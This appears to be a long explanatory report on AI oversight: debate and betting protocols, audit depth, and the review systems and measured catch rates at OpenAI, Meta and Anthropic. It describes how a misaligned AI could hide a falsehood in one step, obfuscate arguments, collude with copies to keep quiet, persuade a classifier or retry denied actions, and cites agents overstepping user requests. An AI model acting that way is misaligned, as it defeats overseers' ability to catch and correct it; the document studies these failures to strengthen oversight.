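The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") extends this idea to any proof that a computer could check in a reasonable time. The prover can rewrite the proof so that a checker who reads only three random bits has a real chance of noticing a false claim. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem does not apply when steps depend on human judgement, because the rewriting needs an exact rule for every step and nobody has one for deciding whether a supplier is reliable.

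*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recovers part of the result for robust arguments, whose conclusion stays the same even if a small share ε of the judgements behind it are wrong. In one version, the AI first commits to its full list of questions and answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it cannot change an answer later. It then proves that the conclusion follows from the list, and the overseer checks a few answers at random. If the conclusion is false, more than a share ε of the answers must be wrong. With ε = 20%, five checks find a wrong answer at least 67% of the time and fifteen find one 96% of the time. With ε = 1%, it takes about 300 checks to reach 95%.

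A chain in which every step is necessary is not robust at all. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. The company could ask for three forecasts of warehouse demand, each based on separate data, and approve the refit only if it would be profitable under at least two of them. A reviewer should directly check facts that have no substitute, such as whether the floor can carry the new racking.

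### Betting on what the judge would conclude

If an opponent already knows which step is false, having them point it out takes less work than checking steps at random. In *Of arguments and wagers*, Christiano (2014) imagines Alice and Bob arguing in front of Judy, who has much less time than they do. They bet on what Judy would conclude if she heard the whole argument. If one of them refuses to bet, Judy can settle the case without listening. If they agree on the odds, she can use those odds as her own probability.

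If both sides expect to win, Judy can bet against each of them and make a sure profit. Suppose each side stakes 60 minutes of her time to win 30. The loser loses 60 minutes, the winner gains 30, and Judy keeps the other 30, which is how long a hearing takes her. Each side accepts this bet only if it thinks its chance of winning is at least two-thirds. If both put their chances at 60%, each would have to stake 90 minutes to win 60 for Judy to cover the hearing. At 51%, each would have to stake 765 to win 735, so Judy rarely hears about small disagreements.

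Christiano counts these minutes in attention points, each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's thinking. Each side starts with a limited supply, and a side that runs out cannot make further claims or use more of her time. Alice and Bob can also bet on smaller claims within the argument. If they disagree about the number of trees in North America, they can split the question by country and then by region until they are arguing about one hill. In the case for the refit, Bob would bet against the false step, and Judy would hear only about that step.

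Over many bets, luck could bankrupt the side that is right, so Christiano suggests limiting each stake to about 1/√N of the total pool when there are N similar claims. With a pool of 1,000 points and 100 claims, the limit is 100 points per claim. A side that won and lost even bets at random would typically finish about 100 × √100 = 1,000 points up or down, so a cautious judge would set a lower limit. Even with the 100-point limit, the stakes can add up to 10,000 points, ten times the pool. Judy can therefore settle far more claims than she has time to hear, because the threat of a hearing is enough to settle most of them.

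The scheme gives the overseer an estimate of the chance that a particular proposal is bad, which earlier models had to assume. But a check can be worthwhile even when Alice and Bob agree on the odds. If both think there is a 3% chance that Judy would find a fault in a $50,000 proposal, there is no gap between their odds to pay for a hearing. The break-even rule still favours holding one, because a $1,000 hearing would prevent $1,500 of expected losses. The odds also predict Judy's verdict, so they don't reflect flaws she would never recognise.

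### Agents that challenge each other

Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, another essay by Christiano, uses such arguments to get work out of ten AI agents when perhaps only one or two are trustworthy. Each agent starts with a budget of points. An agent proposes an action, claims that the overseer would approve of it, and estimates what the overseer would pay for the effort. Any other agent can challenge either claim. If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the proposer earns its fee. If one succeeds, the action is dropped and the challenger receives points from the proposer.

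In a challenge, a rival agent chooses what the overseer checks. The overseer spends time only when agents disagree, so good proposals can go through while taking little of the overseer's time. Christiano guesses that the scheme works only if the arguments themselves work, in which case helpful agents should be able to win points from malicious ones.

Collusion defeats the scheme when every agent that could spot a bad proposal prefers to keep quiet. The essay calls this a significant concern for agents that care only about points. Suppose a bad refit would earn its proposer 100 points and a successful challenge would earn a rival 30. If there were only one rival, the proposer could give it 40 points to keep quiet, and both would gain. With nine independent rivals, the proposer would have to give away more than 270 points, which is more than the 100 it would earn. But nine copies of one model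 might all keep quiet without receiving any points if each expected the same favour later. One agent that wants to help can break the arrangement if it can find the flaw and has points left to bet.

When no agent challenges a proposal, the proposal may be good or the agents may be colluding. The overseer can tell the difference by checking some unchallenged proposals at random, or by submitting proposals it knows to be bad and seeing whether any agent objects.

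### How little a judge has to read

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with contests of this kind, judged by a person. The safety case in the previous section relies on this method, and later theorems show how few parts of an argument the judge needs to examine.

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, describe a method that works like a binary search. Suppose an AI misstates the total of about a million invoice lines. It must also state the total for each half, and at least one of these must be wrong too. An opponent picks a half with a wrong total, the AI splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they reach a single line that the judge can look up. A line picked at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of being the false one. According to Canetti and colleagues, a related protocol is used commercially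 among competing agents and gives them a reason to be truthful. This is encouraging for calculations with exact answers, but less so for a judgement about a supplier.

In doubly-efficient debate, a method from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, one AI writes out every step of its argument, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation.

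Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge has to read. If the calculation has s steps, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the step the opponent chose. The other three bits are the result of that step and its two inputs. For an input of a million bits, this comes to around 20 bits. When the answer depends on every part of the input, any debate needs at least log₂(n) bits, where n is the length of the input. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing, and we don't yet know whether real language models come close to this efficiency. Bits are also a poor measure of a reviewer's time, because one disputed step about the warehouse floor could take an engineer a day to check.

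Human judgement adds more work, since people disagree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of an AI that reviews research on caffeine and leaves out a study as flawed. The AI states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 75%. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the 75%. The number of people needed depends on K, which measures how strongly the final answer can shift when all the judgements shift slightly. This number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it may still be more than a company could afford. As written, the protocol requires about 20 million opinions even when K = 1. A practical version might need far fewer, since proofs like this seldom try to keep such numbers small.

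Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful. If both debaters are copies of a misaligned model, the opponent may never point to the false step.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate also requires a complete written argument that people could in principle check from start to finish. For a very complex project, the AI would ideally break the argument into parts and expand only the disputed ones. But a dishonest AI can then divide the argument so that nobody can tell which part is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

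For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a number that fails this test is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong about at least one range. But if the number is the product of two huge primes, no known method can find such a range in a practical amount of time, so he will probably dispute a range that has no factor and lose.

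In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob instead gives a probability for each of Alice's claims, and she has to show where he is wrong and in which direction. If one claim in ten is false and neither side knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks to pursue is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error falls to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of the error she exposes, so she gets very little for hiding the flaw.

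They prove that Bob can counter a dishonest Alice this way with computing power comparable to hers, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts. The bound on his computing includes the factor 2^(3q), where q here is the number of parts. The factor is about 33,000 for five parts and over a billion for ten.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a small chance δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ·δ of being wrong, for some modest ρ. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A claim that needs all five of its parts to be true has ρ = 5, the worst value for five parts. Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. If a 125-step argument is split into fives three times and every step is necessary, her guaranteed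 reward is 1/625, a very weak training signal.

The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has no stable argument for it. This is the safer mistake when a bad project could do great harm, but the company would turn down some good refits. The first version of the proof contained an error, which a July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

### Checking one claim out of four

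A simpler approach is to ask for a few separate claims in a fixed format and check only some of them. Bańka and Chudziak tested this with their simulated trader and risk manager. The trader could attach four typed claims to a trade: whether it was meant to hedge or speculate, whether its risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes was within the limit, and how confident the trader was. About half the trades were borderline, meaning they obeyed the rules but came within 8% of a limit.

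The risk manager approved at most about 9% of borderline trades without the claims and more than 96% with them. Every borderline trade was acceptable, so the claims prevented many mistaken rejections, though part of this effect comes from the rule against borderline trades without claims.

The researchers then varied how many claims each audit covered. They audited 30% of trades (an "audit intensity" of 0.3) and ran 1,000 simulated trades per setting.

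| Claims checked per audit | Audits that found a fault | Approved trades that broke the rules | Borderline trades approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% | 98% |

Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of a check on one random claim is enough to keep the whole report truthful. The simulation gives little support for this. In their main experiment, under 1% of approved trades broke the rules even with no audits, so audits could prevent very few violations. The rates in the table also represent at most about a dozen bad trades per setting, so the differences between settings could be due to chance.

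In one setting, the trader gained 2 from a bad trade that got through and lost 1 if an audit exposed it. The deterrence condition therefore required at least a two-thirds chance of exposure, but only 30% of trades were audited. Yet just 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules, so something other than the audits must have kept bad trades out.

The zero in the first row is also odd. If full audits find a fault 26% of the time, checking one of the four claims at random should find one at least 6.5% of the time, or in about 20 of 300 audits. Perhaps the trader reported more honestly in those runs, or some faults show up only when an audit compares two claims. The results support asking for checkable claims more strongly than they support checking only one of them.

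Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, work out when one check is enough. In their example, a firm can test a job candidate in maths or coding, and the candidate wants the firm to believe the sum of the two skills is high. The firm lets the candidate choose the probability of each test and treats those probabilities as a claim about the ratio of the skills. A candidate with 6 in maths and 3 in coding should ask for the maths test with probability two-thirds. The firm then infers the untested skill from the tested one and gets a total of 9 whichever test it runs.

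If this candidate asks for equal probabilities instead, the firm infers a total of 12 after a maths test and 6 after a coding test. The average is still 9, so the candidate gains nothing by misreporting.

One check can reveal everything when the skills add up like this, or when each matters less if the other is strong, but not when each matters more if the other is strong. A refit that needs a sound floor, a reliable supplier and enough demand is closer to the last case, so the company should not expect one check to reveal everything.

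### How deep a check should go

When a falsehood spreads through an argument, the first few steps a reviewer checks are the most useful, and the overseer should stop partway. Let ε now be the share of false steps in the justification for a bad proposal, h the chance that a reviewer recognises a false step, and v the cost of checking one step. After n random steps, the detection rate is

d = 1 − (1 − ε·h)^n

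Another step is worth checking as long as

q·L·ε·h·(1 − ε·h)^n > v

The table assumes that each justification has 100 steps, that checking one step costs a hundredth of a full check, and that reviewers recognise 80% of false steps.

| Proposal | Steps to check if a bad case has one false step | Steps to check if 20% are false | Cost of the partial check | Detection rate of the partial check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
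| Small | 0 | 7 | $7 | 70% |
| Medium | 0 | 16 | $160 | 94% |
| Large | 100 | 26 | $5,200 | 99% |

The column for one false step repeats the break-even rule. When falsehoods spread, checks become worthwhile even for small proposals, because $7 of checking prevents about $14 of expected losses. Depth increases much more slowly than the stake, and if the cost per step stays the same, a stake ten times as large justifies checking only about 13 more steps.

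An overseer who checks for deterrence must choose the depth and the audit rate together, because deterrence depends on p·d. Suppose a reviewer needs $50 of time to understand a medium proposal before checking any steps. The cheapest way to deter bad proposals is then to check six steps in about 31% of medium proposals, at an average cost of $34 per proposal. Without that $50 cost, it would be cheaper to check fewer steps in more proposals.

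For large proposals, the audit rate soon reaches 100%, and after that only the depth can increase. With a gain of 50 and a penalty of 20, p·d has to be at least 71%. Checking seven steps of every proposal falls just short, so the company needs to check at least eight. To keep the average loss from a misaligned system below $200,000, it needs to check 19 steps of every large proposal, which costs $3,800 per proposal. No audit rate could meet that tolerance when a full check caught only 80% of bad proposals.

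These figures depend on the 20%, and on reviewers missing different false steps for unrelated reasons. A misaligned system would try to put its falsehood in a single step, or in a kind of claim that reviewers always misjudge. The overseer should therefore refuse large proposals whose justifications are not robust, unless a reviewer can check every step the conclusion depends on. For the refit, that means reading the floor survey in full and sampling only the claims with independent support.

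## Review rules and measured catch rates at AI companies

A reviewer can read one floor survey in full, but a coding agent runs too many commands for anyone to read them all. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic let their agents take the most routine actions without review and have a second AI system check many of the others. All three have published these rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also measured how often their AI reviewers catch dangerous actions.

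### Which actions reach a reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands but normally can't reach the network. It must request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent decides on these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. A reviewing agent examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewing agent, users would have faced 720 prompts.

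The audit rate here is 7.2%, but a fixed rule determines which actions are checked, and actions inside the sandbox never are. The edge of the sandbox resembles Harris and Raviv's spending limit. The rule works well if the sandbox keeps the stakes small. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless, and they don't present Auto-review as a protection against such a model.

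Anthropic's auto mode, now the default for Claude Code on most plans, sorts actions by type. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, partly because the user can inspect the edits later and undo them. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, examines most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it blocks these actions by default, among many others:

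- downloading code and running it
- sending sensitive data to an outside address
- releasing software to a live system
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- permanently destroying files that existed before the session
- merging a code change that no person has approved

Most of these are hard to undo or affect people outside the session, so the list is a rough guide to which actions are high-stakes.

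Meta's RADAR system selects which changes to the company's code can go live without a person reading them first. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident in a live product. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify. For changes written by AI tools, the limit in one large part of the company is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the tool is following instructions on an approved list. A language model then reads each change that qualifies. To approve it, the model has to classify every edit as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

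AI tools get a looser limit than people. This makes sense because each set of instructions covers one narrow task, such as removing unused code, so past results are a good guide to future ones. The instructions qualify for automatic approval only if, over the previous 60 days, their changes caused no incidents and people rejected or reversed few of them. They must also have produced a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues don't state.

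A clean record still leaves some risk. By the rule of three, 1,000 changes without an incident are consistent with an incident rate of up to 0.3%. Meta caps its most trusted instructions at 2,000 changes a day, which could mean six incidents a day at that rate. The cap matters as much as the track record because it limits the damage done before anyone notices a problem.

RADAR's limits are percentiles, which rank changes against each other, while the break-even rule uses the actual chance that a proposal is bad. If all of Meta's code changes became riskier, the safest half would still qualify, unless Meta measures the percentiles against a fixed set of past changes.

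### What the reviewer reads, and what a denial costs

Unlike the checks in the earlier models, Anthropic's classifier deliberately ignores the justification for an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company removes Claude's messages from what the classifier reads so that Claude can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier compares the action with what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, adding Claude's messages and the results of its earlier actions made the classifier worse at catching cases where Claude did more than the user wanted.

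OpenAI's *Auto-review*, by contrast, describes a reviewing agent that reads the messages Codex showed the user and the results of Codex's earlier actions, but not Codex's private reasoning. The agent can also look up missing facts. This access gives it more information but also exposes it to misleading explanations.

A reviewer can ignore the justification for a command that deletes a folder, since the command shows most of what will happen. This would not work for the $5 million warehouse refit, because the reviewer can tell very little from the spending request about whether the refit is worth doing and has to read the case for it.

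In both systems, a denied agent can try another approach. Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves an action. Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits matter because each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If a classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that tried three would get at least one through about 30% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one action tends to block similar ones.

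When an action is denied, the agent loses one attempt and little else, so the penalty F is close to zero. These systems stop bad actions but do little to deter agents from attempting them.

### Meta's lower incident rate

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed had a third of the reversal rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these rates don't show that automated review is safer than human review.

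An example of the risk score's performance in the same paper shows how large this effect can be. The riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, and the other 90% include the remaining 40%. An average change in the risky group is therefore about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as one in the safer group, even if the same people review both. RADAR applies much stricter limits and adds further filters, so selection could explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

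Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Their best evidence on whether human review would have helped is in a footnote. Experts looked at every incident among RADAR's changes and apparently did not think a human reviewer would have caught any of them. This suggests human review would have added little for these changes, though the experts were judging in hindsight.

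Reversals are also an imperfect measure, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change. If fewer people read RADAR's changes, some faults may go unnoticed for longer.

Meta could settle the question by sending a random share of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers. If people would reverse 1% of these changes after human review and 1.5% without it, about 7,700 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. Incidents would be harder to compare because they are rarer. Meta would need about 235,000 changes in each group to distinguish one incident per 10,000 changes from two, and people would have to review every change in one of the groups.

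The same problem affects the evidence on Meta's decision to relax a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable, but they report reversals and incidents only for the whole period, so their figures can't show whether the looser limit let more bad changes through.

### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

For OpenAI and Anthropic, tests with known dangerous actions give direct estimates of the detection rate, d.

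| Reviewer | Test cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial cases of Codex overstepping the user's request | 90.3% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial cases of Codex following hostile instructions in a file or web page | 99.3% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | A hard monitoring benchmark | 96.1% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real cases of Claude overstepping the user's request | 83% |
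| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 89% |
| Paid testers | The same 1,053 commands | 13.6% |

Some of these figures come from easier tests than others. OpenAI's 99.3% covers three kinds of attack, and falls to 90.2% when the test includes others, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious. For the 96.1% figure, a test counts as a success if the reviewer would deny any action in a sequence, which is easier than catching a particular one.

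The 83% is the only figure from real mistakes and the lowest for an AI reviewer. With just 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

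Anthropic could catch more of these 52 cases by blocking more harmless actions. The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage misses 6.6% of the cases but flags 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would be worthwhile when a missed danger does more than about 780 times as much harm as a wrongful block. This condition seems easy to meet, since a wrongful block usually requires only one retry. But at a block rate of 8.5%, Claude would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, and the user would have to go back to approving prompts by hand.

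#### The study of 1,053 testers

The comparison with people comes from the study described at the start, which Anthropic paid for and a research vendor ran. The classifier then judged the same 1,053 commands and caught 937 of them. Its catch rate stayed the same throughout a session, while the testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the exact figures may not apply outside the artificial test environment. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch, since it did somewhat worse on real cases of Claude overstepping.

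In the same study, the testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only slightly, to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be chance, so some commands were apparently hard for both.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes are more likely to be serious. As with RADAR, the two groups may have differed from the start.

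The realistic alternatives to auto mode include running with few or no checks, as well as careful manual approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Inside OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users let Codex run any command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything. A rule that requires a person to approve everything can therefore lead to an audit rate near zero. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who had turned off the checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

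### Why people miss rare problems

Fatigue is one explanation for the testers' decline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

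A third explanation comes from research on visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained a target, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 images in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work, when cancer was rare, than in that session.

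Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand much more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the evidence demanded, so the average shift may be too high.

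#### A falling detection rate with no loss of skill

A simple model shows how much this shift could matter. Suppose each proposal gives the reviewer a feeling of suspicion, measured on a scale. Good proposals average 0 and bad ones average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects anything above a threshold. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reviewer should set the threshold at

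1 + ½·ln((1 − q)/q)

where q is the share of bad proposals and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of bad proposals (q) | Threshold | Bad proposals caught (d) | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. The detection rate falls sharply because, when bad proposals are rare, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible does best by approving nearly everything. Being right as often as possible is the wrong aim when a miss does far more harm than a mistaken rejection. At q = 1%, a reviewer who treated a miss as 99 times worse would move the threshold back to 1 and catch 84% of bad proposals again.

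The earlier models treat d as fixed. In this model, d falls as bad proposals become rarer, which makes deterrence harder. If regular checks lead a proposer to cut its share of bad proposals from 10% to 2%, the share of them that the reviewer catches falls from 46% to 17%. The proposer may then benefit from making bad proposals again, even if the overseer still checks every proposal.

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its commands. Rarity may also help explain this gap, since plans arrive less often. The 39% also includes some requests to revise a reasonable plan, because choosing to keep planning counts as a rejection.

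#### When problems are common

People block a larger share of bad actions when those actions are common, although other differences between studies make it hard to say why. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. But the prompts described each action in plain language, and the task took only about 11 minutes.

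For a second group in Yan's study, an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions, leaving ten prompts, seven of which were for bad actions. People blocked only 53.9% of the bad actions, so a higher share of bad actions doesn't always lead to better detection. Some participants may have approved bad actions because they wanted the extra help. In the first group, for example, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

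A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. This left most decisions until later, and people then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. The group blocked about 40% of bad actions overall, a smaller share than people who had set no rules blocked. An overseer who wants the benefits of commitment has to choose "never" for some things, or at least decide in advance what would justify approval.

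### Planted test cases

Because real threats are rare, airports use software that projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out afterwards whether they spotted the fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance.

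*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants searched for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes, and the researchers planted extra images that contained one of them. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted images and the other in 20%. In the real images, detection of the first letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and detection of the second rose from 66.9% to 69.9%. The second increase could be due to chance.

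Planted cases should therefore resemble the faults the overseer most wants to catch. A finance team that practises on invented supplier quotes may get better at spotting those, but no better at noticing a flaw in a floor survey. This seriously limits the use of planted cases in AI oversight, because a new model may make kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards reporting no target when they were told the correct answer after every image, which was usually that there was no target. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted images, which all contained a target, and participants who got this feedback detected more targets overall. An overseer should tell reviewers immediately when they miss a planted fault, but not send confirmation each time an ordinary approval was correct.

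Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, are more sceptical. They compared two readers per image with one reader who saw enough planted targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in people's ability to distinguish images with a target from those without. They advised against a clinical trial.

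The same result looks better for many AI proposals, because a false alarm about a $5 million refit may mean only another day of questions, while one in cancer screening means more tests for a frightened patient. When a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm, making reviewers more suspicious can be worthwhile even if they get no better at judging. Becker and colleagues also found almost no increase in false alarms, though their task was simpler.

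Planted cases are much cheaper to use on an AI reviewer than on a careful human one. If the true detection rate is about 80%, the overseer needs roughly 60 planted cases to estimate it to within ten percentage points. For medium proposals, at $1,000 a check, that costs $60,000, plus the work of inventing believable bad projects. The company also has to make sure that a planted project doesn't go ahead if a reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's study, the vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approving a dangerous command never ran it.

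### The three proposals with measured catch rates

With the gains and penalties used earlier, a bad medium proposal no longer has a positive expected gain once the chance of exposure, p·d, reaches 20%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the bad proposals they check can't reach that threshold, even by checking every proposal. At a catch rate of 89%, checking about 22% of medium proposals is enough.

| Detection rate (d) | Small | Medium | Large |
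|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 95% | No rate is high enough | No rate is high enough |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 35% | No rate is high enough | No rate is high enough |
| 80% (assumed so far) | 6% | 25% | 89% |
| 83% (auto mode, real cases) | 6% | 24% | 86% |
| 89% (auto mode, planted commands) | 5% | 22% | 80% |

Differences among the good reviewers hardly change the audit rate, but a reviewer who clicks through prompts makes deterrence impossible for all but the smallest proposals. The company could respond by raising the penalty, F. For medium proposals, it would have to raise F from 20 to about 32 and check every proposal.

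A poor check can still be worth its cost. At the 2% bad-proposal rate, a glance at a prompt prevents an average of $136 in losses on a medium proposal. If the glance costs 30 cents of someone's time, the company should keep the prompt under the break-even rule, though it shouldn't expect the prompt to discourage bad proposals.

An AI reviewer is usually cheap enough to check every proposal, so the company no longer needs to choose proposals at random for that stage. It still has to decide when a person should check the proposals the AI reviewer approves. If the AI reviewer catches 89% of bad large proposals, only about 0.2% of the large proposals it approves are bad. A $20,000 human check would then prevent about $9,000 in expected losses, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Under the break-even rule, the human check is worth its cost only if the AI reviewer catches less than about 75% of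 bad large proposals.

The tolerance rule for systems that may be misaligned leads to the opposite conclusion. With the AI reviewer alone, a system that makes only bad proposals would cost the company an average of $618,000 before the first catch, about three times its $200,000 tolerance. Adding a human check that catches 80% of the bad proposals the reviewer misses would reduce the average loss to about $112,000. A company worried about misalignment would therefore need both checks, though it could drop the human one if its main concern were honest mistakes.

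Each answer relies on a catch rate measured on computer commands, which may be much easier to judge than a business case. The second also assumes that the person and the AI reviewer miss different things, which did not fit Anthropic's testers well. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That seems right for a $5 million project too, until someone has measured an AI reviewer's catch rate on proposals of that kind.

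### Sorting by risk without random checks

All three companies decide what to check mainly by the type of action or its predicted risk, much as the break-even rule recommends.

Canada's federal government uses the same principle for automated decisions about people. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) gives each system one of four impact levels, according to how much its decisions affect people and how hard the effects are to reverse. At Levels I and II, a system can decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. The share of decisions that people review can therefore jump from 0% to 100% between Levels II and III, and the 100% includes routine decisions. An official who approves recommendations by reflex could still meet this requirement with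 a detection rate close to zero.

Random checks of approved actions are much harder to find. The published descriptions of Auto-review, RADAR and auto mode don't give a rate for them, whereas the Utah prescribing pilots commit to a monthly sample. The companies may carry out such checks privately, but the follow-up they describe starts with a sign of trouble. At OpenAI, for example, an AI agent examines Codex's logs after a security alert and passes its findings to the security team (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). Meta counts incidents and reversals, and Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged.

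OpenAI and Anthropic sample ordinary traffic to measure how often their reviewers block actions unnecessarily. In OpenAI's comparison, Auto-review approved 99.1% of actions that users had already approved. The other 0.9% could be wrongful denials or bad actions that users should not have approved, and telling which would require examining them carefully. The number of bad actions that both the user and Auto-review approved is also unknown.

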